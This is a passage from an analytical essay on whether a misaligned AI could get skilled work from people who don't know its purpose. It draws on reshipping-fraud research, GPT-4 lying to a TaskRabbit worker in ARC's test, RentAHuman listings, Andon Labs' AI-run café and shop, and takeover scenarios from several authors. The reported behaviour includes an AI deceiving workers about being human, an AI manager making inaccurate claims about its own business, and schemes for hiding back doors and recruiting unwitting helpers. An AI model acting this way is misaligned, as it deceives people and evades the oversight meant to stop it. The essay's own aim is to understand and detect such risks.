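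A worker usually lasted about 30 days from the first parcel. Site A promised $2,500 a month, but Hao and colleagues found no sign in the messages that anyone was paid. One recruit asked about the first pay cheque on day 2 and was still forwarding parcels on day 30, when the operator promised the money by the end of Monday. The recruit asked again on day 36 and got no answer. Workers could reach the operators only through the site, so deleting an account ended the relationship. Some workers faced worse problems than lost wages, because criminals could misuse the identity documents they had supplied and police might investigate them for their part in the fraud.

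This simple work involved large sums. At site C, 5,505 parcels with a recorded price contained goods worth $4.5 million, or about $825 per parcel. At that rate, the average worker there forwarded about $5,600 worth of goods.

Hao and colleagues also estimated that reshipping fraud as a whole brought in $1.8 billion a year. They used a method that ecologists use to count animals, by catching and marking some, then seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Over seven months, 761 cardholders were victims at site A and 3,569 at site C, and only three names appeared at both. If both sites drew victims at random from the same pool, this overlap implies a pool of about 1.55 million people a year, which they multiplied by an average loss of $1,157. The result depends heavily on the number of shared names. Two would have given $2.7 billion and four $1.3 billion. If the sites got their stolen cards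 from different sellers, the overlap is weak evidence of the pool's size. The figures for single sites are much more reliable.

### Why ignorance costs so little here

The job the recruits think they are doing requires almost the same work as the real one. A real shipping company would also want the right item in an intact box with the right label, so a conscientious worker serves the fraud better than a careless one. Conscientious engineers at Crypto AG, by contrast, hindered its covert purpose. The reshipping worker makes no decision comparable to choosing a grade of steel, because the label determines where the parcel goes.

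The task is also short and nearly identical each time. When something unusual happens, the worker can ask. The recruit who never got paid often communicated with the operator about parcels and labels, and the operator could answer such questions truthfully without revealing anything about stolen cards.

Checking is easy too. Some sites require photographs of the goods and the invoice, tracking numbers show where a parcel is, and the buyer can see on delivery whether the box contains the right phone. Checking ability is therefore close to 100% for the faults that matter, but checking can't recover a phone that a worker has kept.

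One failed shipment also doesn't affect the others. In the ten-step example, a single faulty step ruined the project, but if reshippers mishandled a quarter of their parcels, the rest would still arrive. The operators treat losses as a normal expense, and some compensate a fraudster when a worker steals the goods. A principal can tolerate ignorant workers much more easily when their jobs are separate than when each job depends on the last.

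Secrecy still creates problems for the operators, mainly because they have to keep recruiting. Site C used 881 people in nine months, nearly a hundred a month. Hao and colleagues think the operators drop workers after a month to avoid paying them, but a short stay also gives workers less time to become suspicious. Workers have plenty of reasons for suspicion. The parcels arrive in strangers' names, and in one case the customs form described a new $399 games console as a used one worth $90. Post office clerks sometimes asked workers where their labels came from, which made some of them suspicious. The logs don't show how many workers guessed the truth and carried on, so some of the 881 may have known what they were doing.

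Money mules do similar work with payments instead of parcels. A transfer is even easier to specify, since it needs only an amount and an account, and the principal soon knows whether it has arrived. Hao and colleagues review earlier research, including a study of 660 confirmed cases at an Australian bank in 2007, which found that recruits tended to be men aged 25 to 34. Another study they review suggested that the difficulty of recruiting mules, not of stealing account details, limits online fraud. The FBI divides mules into unwitting, witting and complicit. A reliable count of each group would make this division more useful, but bank records don't show what account holders believed.

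The same uniformity that lets uninformed people do the job also makes the fraud easier to recognise from outside. A worker who handles seven parcels sees only seven addresses, but Hao and colleagues looked at the labels from three sites together and found that at least 85% of them at each site were for Moscow and its surroundings. They proposed that postal services use such patterns to pick out parcels for inspection before they leave the country. Keeping the workers ignorant of one another doesn't prevent this, because the post office handles all their parcels.

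## AI systems that have hired people

Reshipping workers get their orders from a website and never meet the person behind it, so an AI system could in principle take that person's place. AI systems have already hired people in a safety test, a shop and a café, and probably through an online marketplace. In the test and both businesses, humans did part of the principal's work, though headline writers often credit the AI with all of it.

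### A question on TaskRabbit

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested the model for dangerous abilities. In one exercise, the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA and, with an experimenter's help, messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by the journalist Joseph Cox, the worker asked, with a laughing reaction, whether the customer was a robot that couldn't solve the puzzle. The model replied that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see. The worker then sent the solution.

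Before replying, the model wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The steps reproduced in Boing Boing (2023) show that it had been prompted to reason out loud. So the model came up with the excuse, but the testers had asked for the reasoning that led to it. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critic's reading of ARC's six-page file on the test by thinkingaides, says the testers also provided the means to pay the worker. ARC's evaluation team, later renamed METR, gives its own account in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023).

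The worker's question is a small example of error-catching. The worker noticed that someone who could find a freelancer and type a message should have been able to solve a simple visual puzzle. But the question was about who wanted the job done rather than how to do it, so a lie was enough to settle it.

The lie wasn't very good. The model told a TaskRabbit freelancer that its claimed impairment was why it needed "the 2captcha service", which is a different business that solves CAPTCHAs for money. The freelancer let this pass, but one worker's response on one tiny job doesn't show how often others would.

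### The RentAHuman listings

In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman opened so that AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software, could hire people. It soon reported 539,000 registered workers. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analysed the 303 job listings publicly visible on the site on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered less than $10.

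Posters could use the website or an API, which let programs post jobs without anyone opening the site. They could also post through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools.

| Channel | Listings | Who may have posted them |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 204 | A person, or software controlling a browser |
| API | 52 | A person's own program, or an AI agent |
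| MCP | 47 | An AI agent, with or without a person directing it |

The two software channels account for 99 listings, or about a third. Some or all of these may reflect a person's decision to hire rather than an AI's, because a person can write the listings and have a short program post them, or tell an AI assistant what to post and approve every word. The count could also miss some AI agents, because one that operated an ordinary browser would look like a person using the website.

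Mehta and Deshkumar looked for other signs of automation. One MCP account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, several accounts reused nearly identical titles, and some listings told workers to send their results directly to a program. For the busiest accounts, this is convincing evidence that nobody typed the listings by hand, but a spammer with a spreadsheet and a script would leave much the same traces.

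The 99 listings also came from only 28 accounts, and five accounts posted 49 of them. The one-third figure therefore reflects the habits of a few early users. The share fell from about 39% in the first five days to 24% afterwards.

### What the workers could see

Workers on RentAHuman see the task but not the aim behind it. In one listing, the worker had to phone a public institution, confirm its opening hours, and report the number dialled, the time of the call and the hours. A worker can do this well without knowing its purpose, and the task looks harmless whatever the purpose is.

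The site also hid the principal without anyone needing a cover story. Each listing had a field for the type of poster, which read "human" for 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through the software channels. Some display names, such as "Claude" and "Cursor Agent", hinted at an AI, but posters could change their names, and one account used three.

Other listings stated their purpose. One offered $90 to a 3D modeller to design a shell for a robot companion. It gave the dimensions and the positions of the screws and camera holes, and included the line "I need a body." Like the machinist with the pump housing, a modeller who knows that the shell has to contain a working robot can notice a hole in the wrong place. Mehta and Deshkumar think the technical detail is consistent with an AI author, but a hobbyist could also have written the listing.

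At least one automated poster made a mistake in its specification. One of the addresses it gave for submitting results was an address that every computer uses to refer to itself. A program running on the poster's machine could use that address, but a worker who tried it would have reached their own computer. Mehta and Deshkumar treat the address as a sign of automation. A worker could also have pointed out the mistake, if anyone was reading the replies.

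Nobody knows whether workers pointed out such mistakes. The study had no access to private messages between posters and workers and did not examine finished work, so it contains no evidence about the quality of that work.

### Abuse, and jobs marked as completed

Two researchers separately checked all 303 listings for abuse. They found several kinds of fraud, impersonation, suspicious information-gathering, manipulation of social media and an attempt to get past a login check. Their six categories add up to 35 abusive listings, but the study's test of filtering rules uses a count of 51, so the total is uncertain. The study's clearest evidence is of people misusing the site. Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out a person behind any of the accounts, so they describe AI agents pursuing goals their users had not approved as only "partially observed".

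Of the five abusive listings for which the study reports application counts, four attracted more than the median of 29. Even if harmful-looking jobs put off more than half of workers, as in the experiments by Lasecki and colleagues, a poster with access to hundreds of thousands of registered workers can tolerate the refusals. But some applicants may not have recognised the harm, and the counts don't show how many would have done the work.

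The site marked 37 listings, or 12.2%, as completed, but 35 of them had no worker recorded as hired, so "completed" may mean only that the poster closed the listing. The other 88% did not necessarily fail, because 168 listings were still open and none was more than about two weeks old.

Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some posters collect the work without hiring or paying anyone. One of them tested this by applying for a job to follow an Instagram page, then following the page and sending proof. Nobody accepted the application or paid. This was only one attempt, and posters could have other reasons for closing a listing, such as losing interest or paying outside the site.

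The figures for filled places are also unclear. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places in total, since a single listing can ask for hundreds of workers. The study counts 295 of these places (2.4%) as filled, but its breakdown by channel gives 0.8%. One sentence also treats the 295 places as 295 listings, which would mean that 97% of listings led to a hire. The safest reading is that the site had far more willing workers than completed hires.

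### A café without a stove

Andon Labs, a startup in San Francisco, has put AI agents in charge of small real businesses. Because it does so openly, its trials show how well AI systems give instructions but not how much concealment would hinder them. In an earlier trial with the company, a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic reports that Claude lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

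In April 2026 the startup opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which was built on Google's Gemini. Mona had a budget of $21,000. Its short brief was to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Mona arranged electricity, internet and permits. To find a barista, it advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers (Fortune, 2026).

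The baristas made the coffee, served customers and received instructions from Mona through Slack. Sprudge notes that the messages often came outside working hours, which is frowned upon in Sweden. The staff knew that their manager was an AI, and customers could find out from a large screen describing the experiment, as Oman Observer reports.

In the first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs. According to the startup's account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), the staff told Mona that they couldn't cook the eggs because the café had no stove. Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid fresh tomatoes spoiling, Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas began displaying such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

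The baristas caught these mistakes because they knew the kitchen and what the food was for. Someone hired only to unload boxes would have had no reason to question the eggs. But Mona could have hidden much from the baristas without losing this help. If the café had been a front, it would still have needed edible sandwiches, and baristas who believed it was genuine would have objected to the eggs just as quickly. But they could not have caught a mistake that mattered only to the hidden purpose.

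Other mistakes came from forgetting. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the bakery's deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Mona forgot old orders once they no longer fitted in the window.

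AP (2026) reported that by May the café had taken in about $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Some of the spending went to setup, so those first weeks can't show whether Mona could have made a profit in the long run.

### The manager that forgot its own rule

The startup's shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, also opened in April 2026. It is managed by an agent called Luna, which originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, describes how the founders asked Luna to set up a profitable shop and gave it a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access. Luna chose the goods, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It also found painters through the review site Yelp, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*.

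Humans signed the lease, and Moneywise reports that they still approve significant purchases. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. Like the café, Andon Market is open about having an AI manager, and its homepage calls the shop San Francisco's "first AI-owned boutique".

Luna had the shop ready for opening day but forgot to schedule any staff, according to SFist (2026). PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while using a contractor website with a menu of countries. It also reports that Luna told a journalist that the shop sold tea, which it doesn't, and that Luna had signed the lease itself. Luna's own reports therefore need checking. Thirteen days in, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, reported growing revenue. An early Good Morning America report put sales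 at $2,000, against about $15,000 spent on stock and about $7,500 in monthly rent.

By August, losses had reportedly reached roughly $62,000 (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). Axel Backlund, one of the founders, had suggested early on that Luna could do individual tasks but might lack strategic ability. That would be a serious weakness in a covert principal, because workers who see only their own tasks can't supply the strategy.

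In August 2026 the shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Humans had a large part in the decision, although headlines such as Perrigo's (2026) *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* credit it to the AI. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* says that Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

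Accounts differ on how Luna handled the lateness before that. NBC Palm Springs says Luna never criticised workers for arriving late, while Stan says it gave warnings and arranged extra training for months. Nearly all the details come from Andon Labs, which benefits from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing the startup. Still, if Andon Labs had only wanted to advertise its AI, it would have had little reason to reveal that Luna had forgotten its own policy.

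Luna recovered because people outside the shop knew the policy existed and could tell Luna to look for it. If a misaligned system forgot part of a hidden plan, workers who had never heard of the plan could not remind it. Better memory would make such reminders less necessary, and models are changing quickly. The shop was still open in December 2026, and a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that Luna now runs on Claude Fable 5.2, a much stronger model than the one that forgot to schedule the staff.

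## What the evidence implies for a misaligned AI that needs human help

People who worry about misaligned AI usually imagine a system much more capable than the agents that ran the shop and the café. In their scenarios, it is at least as capable as a skilled person, and often far more so, but it has no hands, property or legal standing. It relies on people for these, many of whom don't know what they are helping with.

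### The people in the scenarios

Eliezer Yudkowsky's laboratory scenario, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), needs only one unwitting worker. An AI of vastly superhuman ability gets onto the internet, orders proteins from commercial firms, and bribes or persuades someone "who has no idea they're dealing with an AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mix them in a beaker. The mixture assembles itself into a microscopic factory that builds better machines, after which the AI no longer needs people.

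The person with the beaker knows neither the principal nor the purpose. This doesn't harm the work, because the AI has made every difficult decision before the mixing starts. But the scenario requires an AI that can design a working factory out of molecules without having tested one. If the first mixture did nothing, the AI would need somebody to find out why, and a helper who knew only to mix the liquids would be little use. Yudkowsky assumes the AI has this ability. He argues that any AI able to carry out a drastic project would have to do it without a thousand failed tries, partly because people would notice them.

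Holden Karnofsky assumes much less capable AIs in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. They are only about as capable as people, but he estimates that whoever trains the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. People could still switch the computers off, so the AIs would want their own servers and buildings, which human helpers could rent or buy in their own names.

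Karnofsky suggests that AIs might recruit these helpers through deception, threats, or honest promises to treat them well after taking over. Someone who accepts such a promise is close to a witting worker. Others could help unwittingly, for example by manufacturing robots without knowing about a back door that lets the AIs take control.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AIs to rely on people only for a time. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that AIs could first act through people they pay or blackmail, and later through robots and other machinery. The book cites a real chatbot, @Truth_Terminal, that asked its audience on X for money to hire a server and now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. Its account name did not suggest that a human was asking for the money.

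The book also tells a fictional story about an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable bribes researchers, places robots in a remote barn through an intermediary, and has a specialised version of itself design a virus. The virus gets out through a researcher who says he was trying to cure several diseases at his AI's suggestion. He is a skilled worker whose false purpose leads him to do just what Sable needs. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these details as illustrations and predict only the ending.

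Michael Vermeer's team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began as sceptics. In 2025 he described their work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team tried to disprove the claim that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat of extinction. They judged that nuclear war would leave survivors, but that engineered diseases or a huge release of powerful greenhouse gases might not. An AI would need four things to succeed:

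- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the key physical systems
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people

Vermeer lists persuasion and hiding together, but they conflict when the AI needs skilled help, because telling helpers enough to do difficult work also tells them something about the AI's aim.

In reply to RAND, Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* describes an AI that already controls society. It could ask a tiny part of the population to make weapons, "possibly for a bogus reason", and would be in no hurry. Secrecy would hardly matter then, because a worker who discovered the truth would have nobody to tell who could help, and a failed attempt would only delay the AI. The earlier stage, when people can still stop the AI, is harder for it.

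The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wants governments to be more cautious about AI, but he has doubts about that earlier stage. In his blog review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he suspects that the story's robot factories and self-replicating machines would meet practical bottlenecks that nobody has fully accounted for. The difficulty of getting skilled work from people who don't know what it is for may be one of them.

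### Borrowed judgement

A customer who knows little about steel can still get a good pump housing if the shop knows it will be exposed to seawater, because the customer can rely on the machinist's judgement. A principal who hides that detail can't rely on the machinist in this way, and needs roughly the same knowledge to choose the steel and check the finished part.

The principal can still use some of the machinist's skill, because holding a block of steel steady while cutting it is the same job whether the part is for a boat or a fountain. The principal has to make only the choices that depend on the part's purpose.

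An AI that hides a task's purpose from its helpers must make the choices that depend on that purpose itself. That matters little if it needs the helpers only for physical work or a bank account. But if it lacks know-how, it can't make those choices, and the helpers who could don't know the purpose. Covert delegation therefore helps an AI least where it is least competent, which is often where it most needs help.

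An invented example shows how quickly the damage from secrecy grows. An AI makes 20 choices that depend on a project's purpose, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the project. Workers who know the purpose correct half of the AI's mistakes, while workers who don't know it correct none. The table shows the chance that all 20 choices end up right.

| AI's chance of getting each choice right | Workers know the purpose | Workers don't know it |
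|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 36% | 12% |
| 80% | 12% | 1% |

Secrecy removes about a tenth of the most capable AI's chance of success and about nine tenths of the least capable one's. The real difference between them may be larger, because workers would probably find it harder to spot a very capable system's few mistakes. The table leaves out the risk that informed workers report the project. If that risk is high enough, an AI may still do better with ignorant workers, as in the ten-step example, but for an incompetent AI both options would then be bad.

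An AI could try to get the missing knowledge separately. A metallurgist will tell almost anyone which steels resist seawater, without asking about the project. This works when the AI knows what to ask. The officers responsible for Oak Ridge could have asked some of the world's best physicists about uranium in water, but they didn't because they had no idea that the water mattered.

Some knowledge is also hard to get by asking. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says he thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart production. Thousands of people know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and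 that AI may become good at working things out from textbooks and experiments. If she is right, AI will need less human know-how, and hiding a task's purpose from the remaining workers will hinder it less.

### A delivery and a new machine

Suppose an AI wants a courier to take an ordinary box across a city. The courier needs two addresses and a time, and can phone if nobody answers the door. Couriers seldom know why anyone wants a box moved, so the AI isn't withholding anything they would normally use. One choice might depend on the purpose, such as whether the box has to stay cool. Even if the AI got that choice right only 90% of the time, it would succeed 90% of the time with an uninformed courier, and 95% of the time with one who knew enough to catch half its mistakes.

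Suppose the AI wants a new kind of machine, and needs several hundred people to work on it for two years. During development, a component overheats. The engineers can make it heavier, run it more slowly or accept that it will wear out sooner, and the right choice depends on what the machine is for. If they have been misled about its purpose, they will choose whatever suits the false one. The AI can decide what to do about problems raised in meetings, but engineers settle many others without mentioning them, so the AI would have to review thousands of small decisions and recognise the ones that matter.

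With 200 choices of this kind instead of 20, even an AI that gets 99% of them right would have only a 13% chance of succeeding with uninformed workers, compared with 37% if they knew the purpose. Real projects can tolerate more errors, because engineers test their work and repair what fails. But the engineers will test for the false purpose unless the AI decides what counts as passing, and to do that it needs to know what could go wrong.

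Secrecy should interfere less with work that has become routine. The calutron operators did well without knowing what they were making, but scientists who did know had already found most of the faults. An AI that had somehow finished development could hand over production to unwitting workers with little loss of quality.

Some enormous projects also resemble the delivery more than the new machine. In Vermeer's climate scenario, factories would have to make a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases. Workers at a chemical plant can produce a known substance to a standard purity without knowing what the buyer wants it for. The AI's main problem would be hiding an operation of that size from international monitoring.

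### Longer instructions and a better story

An AI can write far longer instructions than any human manager would, and it can answer questions at any hour. Cotra imagines an AI population that depends on a thousand unskilled people, who wear cameras on their heads and take the AI's directions through earpieces. Lee thinks a similar arrangement with tens of millions of people could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. People would still be needed to help a machine at a mine in Chile, for example, or to climb telephone poles. In a podcast interview by Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes superintelligent systems coaching unskilled workers through construction over their phones, as a step towards an economy run by robots.

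If the AI directed the workers itself, no go-between would garble their questions, and the AI could fill many gaps in the specification as soon as they appeared. It could also watch each step instead of waiting for the finished part. But an AI can direct workers minute by minute only if it already knows the job. If it knew nothing about slow neutrons, for example, longer instructions would still omit them.

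Constant availability also doesn't help with mistakes that nobody notices. The analyst who looked up rents in Portland, Maine, would not have phoned to check, having no reason to doubt that Maine was meant. A person following an earpiece may be even less likely to object. The workers in these examples would also know, or soon guess, that a machine was directing them, so the examples provide little evidence about hiding the principal.

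A false purpose that calls for nearly the same work as the true one is a better answer to the argument. In Karnofsky's example of a robot factory, the engineers know they are making robots that have to walk, lift things and avoid catching fire. They can use almost all their judgement, because the AI wants good robots too. The AI has to hide only the back door, much as the FBI hid only the copying of messages from Anom's developers.

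Engineers who care about security will still look for such a weakness and repair it, as they did at Crypto AG. An AI might avoid this by writing the relevant software itself, if nobody else checks it. So for products that people already want, the argument from borrowed judgement gives little protection, and the protection has to come from people who inspect the software.

In some scenarios the AI hardly needs a cover story. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a world that has already handed over warehouses, factories, data centres and most programming to AI systems. Companies did this openly because it was profitable. The people who built the data centres correctly understood their purpose at the time, but didn't know what the AI systems would later do with them. Relying on human helpers' judgement matters mainly when a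 misaligned AI needs something that nobody would otherwise have built.

### Two workers for the same job

Mary Frankel's computing group at Los Alamos did important calculations twice. An AI could likewise give the same job to two people who don't know each other and compare their results. Suppose that in 10% of jobs the instructions are misleading, so every worker makes the same mistake. In the other 90%, each worker independently makes a mistake one time in six. A single worker then delivers a faulty result 25% of the time, as in the ten-step example.

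If the AI accepts a result only when two workers agree, and otherwise hires another pair, it removes nearly all the slips. The chance of getting ten such jobs right rises from about 6% to 35%. Extra workers can't raise it further, because they all have the same misleading instructions. Many of the mistakes that come from hiding the purpose are shared by all the workers in this way. Each extra worker also costs money and is one more person who might become suspicious.

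Comparing results is harder when a task has no single right answer. Two engineers who design a bracket will produce different designs, and the principal has to decide which is better. An AI might judge badly, for example by preferring its own design to a better one from a person.

Favouring its own version of a design would be especially damaging for an AI that delegates covertly. When a worker who doesn't know the design's purpose changes something, the change may be a correction or a misunderstanding, and the worker can't defend it by explaining how it serves that purpose. An AI with this preference would reject many of the corrections that workers had managed to make despite the secrecy. The danger is smaller for something like a bracket, which the AI could test against measurements.

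### Willing helpers and machine workers

Some people might help a misaligned AI even if they knew what it was. The honest promises Karnofsky describes would appeal to somebody who expected the AIs to win anyway, and some of the crowd workers in Lasecki's experiments carried on with tasks that looked harmful. An expert who knows the real goal can supply all the judgement that is lost when helpers are kept uninformed. One such person can be enough to steer a large uninformed staff, as Kjell-Ove Widman did at Crypto AG.

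The AI would first have to find these people, and it can't learn whether an engineer would help or call the police without revealing something. Persuasion could improve its odds. AI systems can already be very persuasive, so recruiting people for a small favour or an ordinary job may not be the hard part.

Agreeing to an ordinary job is still very different from joining a plan to disempower humanity. Persuasion also can't replace a specification. An engineer whom the AI has thoroughly convinced of a false purpose will follow that purpose more confidently, even when it leads to the wrong choice.

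An AI might instead do the work itself, which would require no cover story, or use other AI systems. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects, and models have improved quickly since.

An AI that could do 40% of such projects would still need people for most of them. If a plan needed five of these projects and success on each were independent, the AI would have about a 1% chance of being able to do all five well. It would also have to recognise which of its results were good enough. But if it could do 90% of such projects, the chance would be 59%, so the protection that comes from needing human help could shrink quickly as models improve.

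A misaligned AI could also tell copies of itself the purpose of the work with little risk that they would report it. 80,000 Hours imagines hundreds of millions of AI workers that all share the original's concealed goals. Because such workers would have almost no reason to report, the tradeoff between secrecy and quality would nearly disappear for any work they could do. But copies would also share the original's blind spots, so one might not catch another's mistake.

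Physical work will probably take longer to replace. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI will be able to maintain and expand itself without any human labour. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years. He remembers small delivery robots that worked well around 2020 and seemed about to spread widely, but six years later they still hadn't. He doubts that humanoid robots will soon have hands as good as ours, or last for years without expensive repairs. Cotra thinks the robots' bodies are less of a problem than the software that controls them, which is improving.

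Lee also expects people and robots to divide the work for a long time, with a simple robot doing 90% of a task and a person setting the box of parts beside it. If he is right, many of the last human jobs will be short and simple. An AI could get unwitting people to do them with almost no loss of quality. The protection that comes from AI needing human judgement would then weaken well before AI stopped needing human physical labour.

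### What other people can notice

An AI that hides a task's purpose from its workers has to make up for what they don't know, and doing so leaves more for others to notice. Detailed instructions help a supplier guess the use, as the dimensions of Iraq's steel tubes did. Checking the work by comparing results requires ordering the same unusual thing twice. If the AI gives a false purpose, it may not fit the specification, and a worker who asks about the mismatch leaves a record that others can read.

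A single worker rarely sees enough to draw a conclusion. A company that handles many orders, such as a laboratory supplier or a marketplace like RentAHuman, is better placed to do so.

Most odd orders are innocent. Businesses hide new products from competitors, and many customers write bad instructions. Suppose one order in a million belongs to a dangerous project, and a warning sign appears in half of the dangerous orders and 1% of the others. Only about one flagged order in 20,000 would then be dangerous. If three such signs occurred independently in both dangerous and innocent orders, an order with all three would have about a one in nine chance of being dangerous. That would justify an investigation, but investigating only orders with all three signs would miss seven out of eight dangerous ones. Real signs also tend to occur together in innocent orders, which makes the combination less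 informative.

Many workers will never ask what their task is for. Christiano points out that people are already used to living among processes they don't understand. If he were shown an Amazon warehouse, he would say that it somehow delivers things, and trust that someone had a reason for arranging it that way. That trust is usually sensible, since a courier couldn't keep the job while demanding an explanation for every box. As AI systems make more of the arrangements, fewer people will be able to say what an odd request is for, so such requests will seem less odd.

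Christiano expects AI systems to do most of the monitoring in such a world. They could read every order and compare them, which no human inspector has time to do. This helps only if the monitors don't share the misaligned system's goals. Even then, a good warning does little if nobody acts on it, as happened at Crypto AG.

Governments or marketplaces could also require AI employers to disclose that they are AIs. A misaligned AI might well lie, as GPT-4 did when a TaskRabbit worker asked whether it was a robot. The worker's suspicion was correct but led to no action, and according to 80,000 Hours, the worker received a five-star review and a 10% tip. Under a disclosure rule, the lie would be a violation, so a marketplace could close the account for concealing an AI without first working out what the task was for.

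The rule would be a small burden on honest AI employers. The baristas in Stockholm knew that their manager was an AI and still did their jobs. But knowing that the customer is an AI doesn't tell a worker what the job is for. If AI employers become common, workers may notice the label no more than they now notice the name of a delivery company.

Requiring a statement of purpose would give workers more to check, but it would also expose legitimate business secrets, and a dishonest principal could state a plausible but false purpose. A more practical rule might require every AI employer to name a person who is responsible for the order and can answer questions about it. Workers could then ask that person when two drawings didn't match, and the marketplace could check that the person existed and had agreed to the role.
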